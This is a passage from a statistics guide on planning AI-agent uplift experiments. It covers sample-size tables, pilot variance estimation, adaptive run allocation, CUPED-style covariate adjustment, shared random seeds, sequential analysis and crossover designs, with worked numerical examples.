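If the run variances are equal but an assisted run costs four times as much as a plain one, the plain agent should get twice as many runs. With assisted runs at $4 and plain runs at $1, four assisted and eight plain runs cost $24 per task and leave a run-noise variance of 0.045. Five of each cost $25 and leave a variance of 0.048. The saving is small, so equal numbers are a reasonable default.

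An unequal split matters more when several skill files share one baseline. With four files and equal costs per run, the best design gives the baseline twice as many runs as each file, because every comparison uses the baseline.

Adding runs to only one arm soon stops helping. One assisted run per task with an unlimited number of baseline runs is only as precise as two runs per task in each arm. A large archive of old baseline runs therefore adds less precision than one might expect, and the model or its server may also have changed since those runs.

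### When the number of tasks is limited

Many experimenters use an existing benchmark and can't add tasks. The next table gives the minimum detectable uplift, in percentage points, for a claim about the task population. It assumes the variances of the running example, a 5% significance level and 80% power.

| Tasks | 1 run per arm | 5 runs | 20 runs | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 26.6 | 14.3 | 10.5 | 8.9 |
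| 50 | 20.6 | 11.1 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 14.6 | 7.8 | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| 200 | 10.3 | 5.5 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| 500 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

For a fixed number of tasks, the detectable uplift is proportional to the square root of ω² + σ²_with/K + σ²_without/K, so a figure can be adapted to other variances by multiplying it by the square root of the new sum divided by the old one. For example, tripling the effect variance to 0.09 raises the sum for five runs from 0.078 to 0.138, so the detectable uplift with 100 tasks rises from 7.8 points to 10.4.

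The final column gives the minimum number of tasks, however many runs are made. To detect a 5-point difference, a study with 200 tasks needs eight runs per task in each arm. With 150 tasks it needs 14, and with 100 tasks it needs 130, or 26,000 runs in total. Below 95 tasks, no number of runs is enough.

### Nine runs or 589 tasks

Bjarnason and colleagues seem to contradict this floor. From their ten runs of SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, they calculate that nine runs per agent are enough to detect a 2-point improvement and 36 are enough to detect a 1-point improvement. Both improvements are smaller than the 2.2-point floor for 500 tasks in the table above.

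Their calculation treats the score from one complete pass through the benchmark as a single observation. If the scores of such passes have a standard deviation of s, the number of passes per agent is

K = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² × (s/δ)²

At the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference requires nine passes, and detecting a 1-point difference requires 36. For a 1-point difference, the number ranges from 8 for the steadiest agent in the study to 51 for the least steady. Every pass covers the same 500 tasks, so differences in task difficulty cancel even though the calculation has the form of an unpaired test.

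The variance of a pass is the run variance divided by 500. Substituting that into the expression gives Miller's formula with ω² set to zero, which is the correct formula for a fixed-task claim. The two calculations agree about run-to-run noise and answer different questions. For 500 tasks in the running example, the minimum detectable uplift in points is:

| Runs per task in each arm | Fixed-task claim | Task-population claim |
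|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 | 6.5 |
| 9 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 36 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| No limit | 0 | 2.2 |

A study needs at least 589 tasks to support a claim of a 2-point uplift across a wider population of tasks, and at least 2,355 for a 1-point uplift. A team can use the run counts from Bjarnason and colleagues to find out whether a change to its harness raised its score on SWE-bench Verified. Those counts don't apply to a company deciding whether to install a skill file for its future work, because its future issues will differ from the benchmark's 500 tasks.

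The smallest entries in their table need some care even for fixed tasks. The table lists two runs per agent as enough to detect a 5-point difference at the median standard deviation, but the formula assumes that the experimenter already knows that standard deviation. A t-test that estimates it from four total scores would have only about 45% power. Keeping the result of every task avoids this problem, because 500 tasks with two runs each give a good estimate of the run variance.

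### How large real benchmarks are in practice

Kotawala proposes that leaderboards publish a resolution ratio for each pair of models. This ratio is the number of questions in the benchmark divided by the number needed for 80% power if the true gap equalled the displayed one. A ratio of at least 1 means the gap is at least 2.80 standard errors. A result that just reaches significance, at 1.96 standard errors, has a ratio of about 0.49. In the running example, the 5-point uplift measured on 100 tasks has a ratio of 100/848, or 0.12.

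Kotawala acknowledges that, for a single pair, the ratio adds no information beyond the p-value. But the ratio is in units of benchmark size, so a reader can see at once that a ratio of 0.12 calls for about eight times as many tasks.

Kotawala applied the ratio to five open models on four tests, which gives 40 pairs. Eleven pairs had a ratio below 1, made up of all seven with gaps of 2 points or less and four of the ten with gaps between 2 and 5 points. Every gap above 5 points was resolved. Each model answered each question once. These tests are much larger than most agent benchmarks.

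The 12,032 questions in MMLU-Pro, a test covering 14 academic subjects, were not enough to distinguish the models in four of the nine pairs of adjacently ranked models in the top ten. The number of unresolved pairs rose to six after Kotawala accounted for the grouping of questions by subject. The fourth- and fifth-ranked models were 6.6 points apart, a gap that 432 independent questions would have been enough to detect. Because the gap came mostly from certain subjects, the requirement rose to 13,621 questions. A skill file that helps with only one kind of task could similarly raise the number of tasks an uplift study needs.

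Agent benchmarks are smaller because each attempt is expensive. *OpenGameEval* (Turkel, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 84 game-building tasks in the editor for the gaming platform Roblox, with 16 attempts per task. For the median pair of models, the minimum detectable difference was 9.2 points with a paired analysis (ranging from 6.2 to 11.7 across all pairs) and 18.3 points without one. The paired test detected a difference between the models in 34 of the 78 pairs, and in 15 after correcting for multiple comparisons.

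Even unlimited attempts could not have lowered the minimum detectable difference from 9.2 points to below about 7.4. The run variance of a pass-or-fail outcome is at most 0.25, so with 16 attempts per model, run noise adds at most 0.031 to the variance of the difference on a task. A minimum detectable difference of 9.2 points implies a total variance of about 0.09, so the effect variance must be at least 0.06, twice the value in the running example. Results on individual tasks also show that the models have different strengths. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash were 0.1 points apart on average but differed significantly on 17 tasks, with one model ahead on 8 and the other on 9.

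Another approach is to estimate how much of an existing benchmark an experimenter could have skipped. In *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, Huang (2026) replayed agents' published results as if the tasks had arrived in random order. Huang counted a share of the tasks as sufficient if it rarely differed from the full benchmark on which agent was better, represented every group of tasks in proportion, and left at most 25% of comparisons undecided.

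The sufficient share of tasks was 15% for AppWorld, 25% for tau-bench and 90% for SWE-bench Verified. On SWE-bench Lite, which has 300 tasks, even 95% was not enough. Comparisons that used too few tasks were mostly inconclusive rather than wrong. With a quarter of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, for example, 94% of comparisons were inconclusive and wrong conclusions were rare. The sufficient share of SWE-bench Lite fell to 35% when one agent had to lead by more than 10 points to count as better.

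Fifteen percent of AppWorld, or 88 tasks, may not be enough for an uplift study. In 128 of the benchmark's 153 pairs of agents, one led by more than 5 points, so most of the comparisons were easy. Huang also treats the completed record as the truth, so a subset that picks the same winner as the full benchmark counts as correct even if that agent won through lucky runs. Huang limits the findings to the completed records for this reason.

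### Estimating the variances from a pilot

The sample size the formula gives is only as accurate as the variance estimates used to calculate it. An experimenter can get these estimates from earlier data on similar tasks or from a pilot, a small preliminary study with several runs per task in each arm. The correction for run noise described earlier then separates the effect variance from the run variance.

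A pilot gives a much better estimate of run variance than of effect variance. Suppose a pilot for the running example has 20 tasks and five runs per arm, for 200 runs in all. Both arms of every task provide information about run variance, but the effect variance must be estimated from only 20 differences. The true variance of those differences is 0.078. If they follow a normal distribution, a pilot that measures exactly 0.078 gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.045 to 0.166. A main study with five runs per arm would therefore need between 142 and 522 tasks. The interval for the effect variance alone would include zero.

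The uncertainty is worse if the help affects only a few tasks. In one version of the running example, a skill file raises the success rate by 65 points on one task in 13 and does nothing on the rest. A pilot of 20 tasks has a 20% chance of containing none of the tasks that benefit. The experimenter would then estimate both the uplift and the effect variance as near zero, and might abandon a useful file or plan a main study that is far too small.

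One precaution is to plan with a value near the top of the interval. Another is to calculate the number of tasks for several plausible effect variances and check whether the budget covers each number. With one run per arm, the split between the two kinds of variance does not matter, and Wang's rule that the total is roughly p(1 − p) is a starting point. At a success rate of 42.5%, the rule gives an estimate of 768 tasks instead of 848.

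The uplift to plan for, δ, should be the smallest uplift that would change a decision, such as whether to install the file, rather than the uplift measured in a pilot. In a pilot with 100 tasks and one run per arm, a measured gain is significant only if it exceeds 10.2 points. An experimenter who took 10.2 points as the true uplift would plan a follow-up with 204 tasks, which would have only about a 28% chance of detecting the real uplift of 5 points.

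Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a misleading small first result. One agent configuration led another by 5.4 points on a family of five tasks, each run once, with a 30-point advantage on a single task. After three runs per task and configuration, the lead was 0.35 points, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.74. The 30-point advantage, which came from one unusually low baseline score, had vanished. At the same variance, detecting a 0.35-point difference takes about 240 times as many tasks as detecting a 5.4-point difference. Jarmak limits the conclusion to those five tasks, which are also too few to estimate how the effect varies elsewhere.

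A large study that runs most tasks once per arm can estimate its run variance by repeating a random subset of tasks. With 848 tasks, repeating 200 once more in each arm adds 400 runs to the original 1,696. These repeats give an estimate of about 0.12 for each arm's run variance, with a standard error of 0.015.

*Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this idea for the score of a single model. It considers 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each and a budget of 1,100 runs. If all five runs of every task would agree, one run per task gives exactly the right score, but the evaluator cannot know this in advance. The paper's design runs every task once and a random 220 tasks a second time, then uses the number of disagreements to bound the error from the skipped runs. The resulting confidence intervals were narrower than those from choosing 1,100 runs at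 random in 15 of 16 model configurations, by a median of 30.6%. They apply only to the score over the 4,400 planned runs, so they leave out the uncertainty from choosing tasks.

### When to simulate instead

The sample-size formula assumes that the average difference is roughly normal and that the experimenter knows its standard error. The formula works well with several dozen tasks or more and moderate effects. Kotawala checked it on three pairs of models by drawing 1,000 random samples of the recommended size from each pair's real results. McNemar's test was significant in 80% to 83% of the samples, close to the intended 80%.

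The exact version of McNemar's test is more conservative. In Kotawala's simulations with 500 questions, designed to have 80% power, the exact test had a median power of 76% and was about 10 points below the target in the worst case. A study that uses the exact test should include some extra tasks.

The choice of test matters most when the help has a large effect on a few tasks. Suppose again that a skill file adds 65 points on one task in 13, and that the agent runs each task so many times that run noise disappears. The formula gives 95 tasks for 80% power. A paired t-test is significant if at least four of those tasks benefit, which happens 94% of the time. The sign-flip test is significant only if at least six benefit, which happens 75% of the time.

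An experimenter can estimate the power of more complicated designs by simulation. For each simulated task, the computer draws a probability of success without AI and an effect of AI help. It then generates pass-or-fail outcomes for the planned number of runs and applies the planned test. After several thousand repetitions, the share of significant results estimates the power. Repeating the simulation with an average effect of zero gives the false positive rate.

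Simulation is worth doing if there are fewer than about 30 tasks, if tasks come in a few large clusters, if the planned test is exact, or if the experimenter expects many zeros and a few large gains. It still needs good inputs. A simulation that draws every effect from a bell curve will miss the problem in the skill-file example.

### Spending runs where they are needed

So far every task has received the same number of runs, but a task that the agent passes half the time needs more runs than a task it always passes. For a fixed-task claim, the best division of a fixed number of runs gives each task a share proportional to its standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)), where p is the agent's pass rate on that task. Statisticians call this Neyman allocation. It is hard to apply because nobody knows p in advance.

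*Position* (2025), which argues that evaluations need an explicit theory of capability, suggests running every question a few times to estimate its standard deviation, then dividing the remaining runs among the questions in proportion to those estimates. With pass-or-fail outcomes, a small pilot can wrongly estimate a standard deviation of zero. For example, a question with an 80% success rate passes both of two pilot runs 64% of the time, and the procedure then gives it no more runs.

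Allocation based on poor variance estimates can be worse than equal allocation. *TS-Neyman* (2026) used random draws to reflect the uncertainty about each group's variance. On real data, this method's mean squared error was roughly 7% to 14% lower than with equal allocation. Simple methods that treated the estimated variances as exact could do more than ten times worse when the pilot was small. *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling* (2026) notes that earlier theory covers very large samples and does not establish when adapting beats equal allocation in small ones.

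Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) report the most relevant measurements in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*. They collected 1,024 answers to each of 1,418 problems from six models, so they knew the success rates almost exactly, and then simulated smaller evaluations. Their method starts with a few runs of every problem. It combines each problem's results with the pattern across all problems, so a problem with only successes still counts as somewhat uncertain. It then allocates the remaining runs, with at least one for every problem.

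Compared with equal allocation, the method reduced the variance of the score by 12.8% with an average of eight runs per problem and by 33.6% with 64. Knowing the success rates exactly would have allowed a reduction of about 60%. The method did worse than equal allocation in only one of the 107 combinations of model and test group, and by at most 2.4%.

Reusing the pilot runs can bias the estimate, because a task's early results determine how many more runs it gets. Suppose an agent passes a task 90% of the time, and the experimenter runs the task twice, then adds eight runs only if the two results differ. Averaging all the runs gives an expected success rate of 95.8%. Two early successes end the testing with an estimate of 100%, but an early failure is usually averaged with eight more runs, most of which succeed. A task with a 50% success rate has no such bias, so a skill that raises the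 rate from 50% to 90% would appear to add about 46 percentage points on average instead of 40.

Shen and colleagues avoid the bias by calculating one score from the pilot runs and another from the later runs, then combining them with weights chosen before the evaluation starts. Each score is unbiased, so the combination is too.

In an uplift study, the method reduces only run noise, so a fixed-task claim gets the full reduction in variance and a task-population claim gets a smaller one. If the same percentages apply to both arms of the running example, a task-population claim would need 177 tasks instead of 189 with eight runs per arm, and 103 instead of 106 with 64 runs, because there is little run noise left to remove. Equal allocation is simpler and loses very little in either case.

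Adaptive allocation is far more useful for finding failures than for measuring an average. In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) replayed 824 recorded attempts at 70 airline customer-service tasks, including 24 tasks that the agent never failed. They scored each failure by seriousness, with irreversible actions scoring highest. With 50 attempts, a method that favoured risky tasks that the agent was likely to fail reached 86% of the maximum possible score, compared with 25% for equal allocation. The failure rate in those 50 attempts would greatly overstate how often the agent fails, so a study that also estimates uplift needs a separate set of runs chosen without regard to the results.

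## Which variance-reduction methods from A/B testing help

Technology companies have long had to detect small effects in noisy data. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares an outcome such as purchases. Large differences between users can hide a valuable improvement. Deng, Xu and colleagues (2013), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Online Controlled Experiments by Utilizing Pre-Experiment Data*, proposed CUPED, which uses each user's behaviour before the experiment to remove the predictable part of those differences. On Microsoft's Bing search engine, it reduced the variance by about 50%, so an experiment needed only about half as many users.

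Let Y be the outcome and X a covariate, which here means something known before the experiment that helps to predict Y. The CUPED estimate is

adjusted uplift = (mean Y with help − mean Y without) − θ × (mean X with help − mean X without)

Random assignment gives both groups the same X on average, so the subtracted term has an expected value of zero and causes no bias, whatever the value of θ. In any one experiment, though, one group will have a higher X by luck. The adjustment removes the part of the difference in Y that this luck explains. The variance is lowest at

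θ = Cov(Y, X) / Var(X)

which is the slope of a regression of Y on X. At this value, the variance is 1 − r² times what it was, where r is the correlation between the covariate and the outcome.

Suppose an agent completes 48% of 100 tasks with a skill file and 40% of a different 100 without it. An older version of the agent completed 44% of the first set on average and 40% of the second, so the arm with the file got easier tasks. If θ is 0.8, the adjusted uplift is 8 − 0.8 × 4 = 4.8 points. If r is 0.6, the variance falls by 36% and the standard error falls from 7.0 points to 5.6. Without the adjustment, that precision would take 156 tasks per arm.

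### Why CUPED does nothing in a paired study

If both arms run the same tasks, the mean of X is the same in both, so the adjustment is θ × 0, however well X predicts the outcome. Pairing has already removed task difficulty, including the parts that no covariate measures.

More elaborate versions have the same limit. Some companies estimate a separate θ for each arm and compare that arm's mean X with the mean over both arms. When both arms use the same tasks, these differences are also zero.

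Regressing the difference between arms on a centred covariate leaves the estimated uplift equal to the plain average of the differences, but may reduce the reported standard error. In the running example with 20 runs per arm, a covariate that perfectly predicted the per-task effect would reduce it from 2.0 points to 1.1. The smaller figure is right for a fixed-task claim but too small for a task-population claim, because it leaves out the variation from sampling tasks.

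Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Trustworthy Online A/B Testing*, describe the same error in experiments at ByteDance. The standard error for CUPED with separate coefficients can be too small when the users in an experiment are a sample from a larger user base. The problem was slight in their data, where 95% intervals contained the true effect 94.3% of the time when one user in eight took part, but it grows with the difference between the two coefficients.

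### When tasks or people are split between arms

Covariate adjustment is most useful in trials with people, because they can't attempt a task afresh after solving it. A good covariate is each participant's score on a similar test taken before anyone has access to AI. Adjustment reduces the variance between people or between tasks, but it can't reduce run variance, because nothing known beforehand predicts how chance will affect a run.

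*Optimal Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (Najmi and Keselman, 2026) derives the best possible adjustment. For arms of equal size, the ideal covariate is the average of each task's expected outcomes with and without AI help. In the running example with one run per task, it would reduce the variance by 48% and the standard error from 7.0 points to about 5.0. This is slightly better than the 5.2 points of a paired study with the same number of runs, because a split study covers 200 tasks instead of 100. But the experimenter would have to know the exact difficulty of every task, which pairing doesn't require.

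The limit on how much adjustment can narrow a confidence interval can be much higher when each observation is an average. In *CUPED on Steroids*, Pankratev and Arora (2026) study experiments that switch whole regions of a marketplace between two conditions from hour to hour. Each region has about 180 observations per hour, so individual noise mostly averages out. By their formula, adjustment can narrow the interval by up to 94%, compared with up to 28% for the agent with one run per task.

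Measured savings are usually far below the ceiling. Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments*, tested whether a language model's predictions of human behaviour make good covariates. In two survey experiments with 600 people each, GPT-5.4 predicted each participant's answer from a profile. They also analysed 5,000 users from a test of a search-ranking algorithm. Pankratev (2026), in *Design-Aware Variance Reduction for Switchback Experiments*, compared methods in a simulated marketplace.

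| Setting | Covariate | Variance removed |
|---|---|---|
| Bing | Users' earlier behaviour | about 50% |
| Search ranking | Users' earlier conversions | 15.5% |
| Search ranking | Earlier conversions and a language model's prediction | 16.4% |
| Survey on green energy | A language model's prediction | 13.7% |
| Survey on organ donation | A language model's prediction | 2.1% |
| Simulated marketplace | Earlier outcomes | 20% |
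| Simulated marketplace | A machine-learning prediction | 75% |

The 75% depends on Pankratev's assumption that the prediction explains half of the variation in outcomes. For trials with people, the reviews that Arbour and colleagues cite are a better guide. The median reduction was roughly 25% in eight large social experiments. In 50 biomedical trials, it was 13% for continuous outcomes and 5% for outcomes with two values, such as pass or fail.

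Arbour and colleagues also show that using predictions to replace people, rather than as covariates, can reverse the sign of an estimated effect. A "digital twin" analysis uses the model's prediction for what each participant would have done in the other arm. In the green-energy experiment, this changed the estimated effect from +25 points to −20.

A common alternative to calculating θ directly is regression adjustment, in which a regression predicts the outcome from the arm and the covariate. The simplest version uses one slope for both arms, which can increase the standard error. At ByteDance, the equivalent form of CUPED more than tripled the standard error in about 0.1% of experiments. According to the formulas of Zhang and colleagues, an increase can happen only when the arms differ in size and the covariate predicts the outcome differently in each. Using equal arms or fitting a separate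 slope for each arm avoids the problem. The standard error should also allow for unequal variances. When three quarters of the users received the treatment, the ordinary formula gave 6.8% false positives at the 5% level, while a robust formula gave 4.6%.

A flexible model with many covariates can fit the noise in its training data. Pankratev and Arora found apparent gains in precision that vanished on data not used to fit the model. To avoid this problem, analysts can use cross-fitting, in which they divide the data into parts and predict each part with a model fitted only to the others.

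Trials that assign whole teams or companies must also account for the dependence between users in the same group. LinkedIn tests features for business customers by contract, and a contract may cover two users or more than 10,000. Ba, Garg and colleagues (2025) report in *Enterprise Experimentation with Hierarchical Entities* that analysts often calculated the variance of revenue per user as if it were an ordinary average, although users on the same contract are not independent. The correct method treats revenue per user as a ratio of two contract-level totals. At LinkedIn, flexible models then removed up to 30% more variance than CUPED. Adjustment does not make up for having too few groups. In Pankratev's simulations with ten or fewer regions, 95% intervals contained the true effect only about 82% of the time, with or without adjustment.

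### Using a larger pool of tasks

In a paired study, a covariate can still help if it predicts the per-task effect and the experimenter knows its average over a larger pool of tasks. The adjusted estimate is

adjusted uplift = mean difference − β × (mean X in the sample − mean X in the pool)

where β is the slope of the per-task difference on X. This multiplies the effect variance, ω², by 1 − r², where r is now the correlation between the covariate and the per-task effect.

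In the version of the running example where a skill file adds 65 points on one task in 13 and nothing on the rest, suppose the tasks that benefit are exactly those that mention a certain software library. A company searches its 5,000 past tickets and finds the library's name in 7.7% of them. By chance, 12 of the 100 tickets in the study mention it, which raises the expected measured uplift to 7.8 points. Adjusting for the difference between the two shares brings it back to 7.8 − 65 × (0.120 − 0.077) = 5.0 points.

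A perfect covariate like this one removes the whole ω² term. This lowers the standard error from 2.0 points to 1.1 with 20 runs per arm, but only from 5.2 to 4.9 with one run per arm. A covariate with r = 0.5 would give a standard error of 1.9 points with 20 runs per arm. Experimenters mostly know beforehand how difficult a task is, which may be a poor predictor of how much the file will help. The slope is also hard to estimate in this example, because a typical sample of 100 tickets contains only about eight that mention the library.

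Stratified sampling uses the same information when choosing the tasks. The experimenter divides the pool into groups, or strata, and samples each in proportion to its size, taking eight tickets that mention the library and 92 that don't. This removes the part of ω² that comes from differences between the groups. The analyst must calculate the standard error from the variation within groups, because the usual formula doesn't account for the improvement.

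Stratifying by difficulty helps a split study but does little for a paired one. An experimenter can also sample a rare group more heavily to learn more about it, but must then weight each group by its share of the pool. With 50 tickets of each kind, the unweighted average uplift in this example would be 32.5 points.

### Combining cheap scores with human grades

Some outcomes need human judgement, such as whether a report would satisfy a client. A language model can grade every run cheaply, but it may be biased. An experimenter can combine the two by having people grade a random subset of the tasks:

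estimate = mean human difference on the subset − α × (mean automatic difference on the subset − mean automatic difference on all tasks)

Each difference is the score with AI help minus the score without it. The automatic grader's scores serve as a control variate, the general technique behind CUPED. If the grader scores one arm too high, for example by giving long answers higher scores, the estimate remains unbiased because the same error appears in both automatic averages and cancels.

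With the best α, the variance of the estimate is

(variance of the human differences / n) × [1 − r²(1 − n/N)]

where people grade n of the N tasks and r is the correlation between human and automatic differences. Suppose the agent attempts 1,000 tasks once in each arm, people grade 200 of them, and the human differences have the variance of the running example, 0.27. Human grades alone give a standard error of 3.7 points. Automatic scores with r = 0.5 lower it to 3.3, the same as 50 more human-graded tasks. With r = 0.9 it would be 2.2.

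Because the study is paired, the grader has to detect differences between two attempts at the same task. A grader that can tell easy tasks from hard ones may look accurate overall but still have a low r.

In *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025) used automatic graders to reduce the number of human judgements needed to compare the answers of two language models. Existing graders reduced it by up to 12.2%, and graders with further training on human judgements reduced it by up to 24.8%. If automatic scores cost almost nothing, the fraction saved is r², where r is the correlation between automatic and human scores, so these figures correspond to correlations of only about 0.35 and 0.50. An experimenter can estimate r from a small number of human grades before deciding whether to use the method.

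Prediction-powered inference is a closely related method that starts from the automatic scores and uses human grades to correct their bias. In its basic form, α is fixed at 1. If the human and automatic scores have the same variance and the automatic ones are plentiful, the estimate's variance is 2(1 − r) times what human grades alone would give, so the method raises the variance whenever r is below 0.5. In Arbour and colleagues' two survey experiments, the uncalibrated method raised the variance by 8% and 36%. Estimating α from the data avoids the problem except in very small samples.

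All these methods require people to grade a random subset of the runs. If they grade only the runs that look suspicious, the correction applies only to those runs.

### Graded scores instead of pass or fail

A graded score, such as the share of a task's checks that the agent passes, can reduce run variance because it keeps information that a pass-or-fail result discards. Suppose a task has ten independent checks, and the help raises the chance of passing each from 90% to 92%. The chance of passing all ten rises by 8.6 points, from 34.9% to 43.4%, while the average share of checks passed rises by only 2 points. But the graded score varies so much less that a study of such tasks would need about 36% fewer runs to detect the change.

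This advantage disappears if the checks tend to pass or fail together. The graded score also measures something different from task completion. A skill file might help an agent pass more checks without completing any more tasks, which could be worthless to a user who needs working software. Researchers should therefore choose the main outcome beforehand and report the completion rate alongside any graded score.

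### Shared random seeds

The variance formula for a paired study assumes that luck in one arm is independent of luck in the other. If both arms use the same random numbers, some of that luck may cancel:

variance of the measured difference on a task = ω² + σ²_with + σ²_without − 2 × covariance of the two arms' luck

In the running example, a correlation of 0.5 between the two arms' run-to-run noise would reduce the number of tasks needed from 848 to 471, the same reduction as adding a second run in each arm.

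Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, tested shared random numbers on language models. Their sampler draws a random number for every possible token, adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. Two models that assign the same probabilities therefore choose the same token if they share random numbers. On computer-science questions, sharing them reduced the number of samples needed to compare two sizes of Llama model by 40%. The reduction reached 75% for very similar models and was almost zero for very different ones.

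Those tests mostly used short answers. A skill file changes the agent's input from the start, and after the first different token the two arms apply the same random numbers to different contexts. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) analyses how this divergence weakens the link between runs. The agreement breaks down if the sampler sorts tokens by probability, because a small change in the order makes the same random number select a different token. Changes in batch size can also break the match even when the seed is fixed, as they can when repeating a run at temperature 0.

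Randomness in the task environment may be easier to share between arms. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) compared two government policies in a simulated economy, using the same 22 seeds for both. Outcomes under the two policies correlated at 0.68 to 0.99. For one measure of inequality, the 95% interval for the effect was −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing and −0.097 to 0.018 without it. An agent test with simulated customers could similarly give both arms the same customers with the same random behaviour.

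Each event must get the same random number in both runs. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) describes epidemic models in which one extra infection uses up numbers from a shared stream, so every later event gets a different number than in the baseline. An extra tool call could do the same in an agent test. Deriving each number from the identity of its event, such as a customer's third reply, prevents this.

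Each task should also have its own seed. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) found that using one seed for all questions pushed a model's multiple-choice answers towards the same letters within each pass. The shares of A, B, C and D varied between passes almost 12 times as much as expected by chance. The number of correct answers was not more variable in that test, but it could be in a test where most correct answers have the same letter.

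Sharing seeds leaves the expected uplift unchanged but changes how often one arm beats the other. With shared seeds, Corvelo Benz and colleagues found more ties between similar models, and a tie for first place in a ranking by win rate became a clear lead. If sharing seeds makes the two arms' results negatively correlated, the uplift estimate becomes less precise. Sharing seeds is worth trying where the experimenter controls the sampler, but a study should not count on a gain in precision until a pilot has measured it.

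When the two arms produce identical outputs, they contribute zero to the difference and don't need to be graded. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) uses this to reduce the amount of scoring.

### Adjusting for something the help changed

A covariate must be something that the help cannot affect. *Zero to Hero* (2021) states the general condition for CUPED: the term that the analyst subtracts must have an expected value of zero. If the help changes X, the expected value of the adjusted estimate is

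uplift − θ × (effect of the help on X)

Run length often predicts success, but adjusting for it can hide a real uplift if the skill file changes how long runs are. Suppose short runs succeed 30% of the time and long runs, in which the agent tests its work, succeed 60% of the time. Without the skill file, a third of runs are long and the success rate is 40%. The file tells the agent to test its work, so half of its runs are long and the success rate is 45%. The uplift is 5 points. But θ is 0.30 and the file raises the share of long runs by a sixth, so the adjustment subtracts 0.30 × 1/6 = 0.05, or 5 points, and the adjusted uplift is zero.

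The bias can also make a useless file look helpful. Suppose half the runs are short and succeed 60% of the time, and the rest are long because the agent got stuck, and succeed 20% of the time. A file that only adds reading time turns half of the short runs into long ones. The overall success rate is still 40%, but the success rate of long runs rises from 20% to 33%, while that of short runs stays at 60%. An analyst who compares runs of similar length would conclude that the file helps.

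In a paired study, any covariate fixed before the runs gives an adjustment of exactly zero. A nonzero adjustment means the covariate differed between the two runs of a task, and the analyst needs to find out why. Some such covariates are legitimate. For instance, the load on a shared server just before each run may predict timeouts, and the help can't affect it if the order of the runs is random. *From Augmentation to Decomposition* (2023) extends CUPED to data collected during an experiment and reports much larger reductions in variance than earlier data alone can give, but the condition on the expected value still applies.

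Greater precision makes a biased result more misleading. In Pankratev's simulations, the effects of some treatments carried over into later hours strongly enough to reverse the sign of the estimate. The unadjusted analysis produced a significant result in the wrong direction 11% of the time, and the most precise method did so 38% of the time.

### Looking at the results early

Sequential methods can reduce the average number of runs by letting experimenters stop a study as soon as the answer is clear, but they don't reduce any of the variance terms.

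Without a correction, every look at the data adds another chance of a false positive. If a skill file has no effect and an experimenter tests it at the 5% level after each fifth of the tasks, stopping at the first significant result, the chance of a false positive is about 14%. It is about 19% with ten looks and approaches 100% if the looks continue indefinitely. Doubling the size of a study because the first result was not significant adds a second look, which raises the rate to about 8%.

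A group-sequential design fixes the number of looks beforehand and sets a stricter threshold for each. The widely used O'Brien–Fleming rule makes early stopping very difficult and keeps the final threshold close to the usual 1.96 standard errors. For the running example with one run per arm, five looks and 80% power, it requires these results:

| Look | Tasks so far | Standard errors from zero | Measured uplift needed |
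|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 174 | 4.56 | 18.0 points |
| 2 | 349 | 3.23 | 9.0 points |
| 3 | 523 | 2.63 | 6.0 points |
| 4 | 698 | 2.28 | 4.5 points |
| 5 | 872 | 2.04 | 3.6 points |

The maximum is 872 tasks instead of 848. If the true uplift is 5 points, the study uses about 700 on average. If the file is useless, the study will nearly always run to the end unless the plan also includes a rule for stopping early when a benefit looks unlikely.

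A study that stops early tends to exaggerate the effect. To stop for a gain at the second look, a study must measure an uplift of at least 9 points, almost twice the true value. Researchers should report early stopping and use an estimate that corrects for it.

An always-valid confidence sequence lets the experimenter look at the results any number of times, at any point in the study. It is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true uplift. These intervals are wider than ordinary ones, by about 55% under one common method, even at the sample size the experimenter tuned it for. With 848 tasks, the interval would extend 5.4 points either side of the estimate instead of 3.5. In an agent study, the experimenter decides when each batch of tasks runs, so a few planned looks are usually the better choice.

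Each batch should be a random sample of the tasks, and the analyst should wait until both arms have finished the whole batch before analysing it. Agents often finish easy tasks quickly and spend longest on those they eventually fail, so analysing early would over-represent quick tasks. It would also favour one arm if the help changes the agent's speed.

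## Crossover designs with people, and their counterpart with agents

People cannot attempt a problem afresh once they have solved it, but they can work on one task with AI and a similar task without it. In the standard two-period crossover design, a random half of the participants work with AI first and without it second, and the other half do the reverse. Because everyone works both with and without AI, differences in skill between people cancel, much as differences in difficulty between tasks cancel when an agent repeats the same tasks.

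### How many participants a crossover saves

Suppose results in each arm have variance s² across people, and one person's two results have correlation ρ. If an experimenter splits N people into two equal groups, each group's average has variance 2s²/N, and the difference between the averages has variance 4s²/N.

In a crossover, each person supplies the difference between two results, which has a variance of s² + s² − 2ρs² = 2s²(1 − ρ). Averaging over N people gives 2s²(1 − ρ)/N. The ratio of the crossover's variance to that of the separate groups is

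(1 − ρ)/2

For the same precision, a crossover also needs this fraction of the participants that separate groups need. When ρ is 0.6, the fraction is 20%. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation with 80% power then takes about 126 people in separate groups and about 26 in a crossover.

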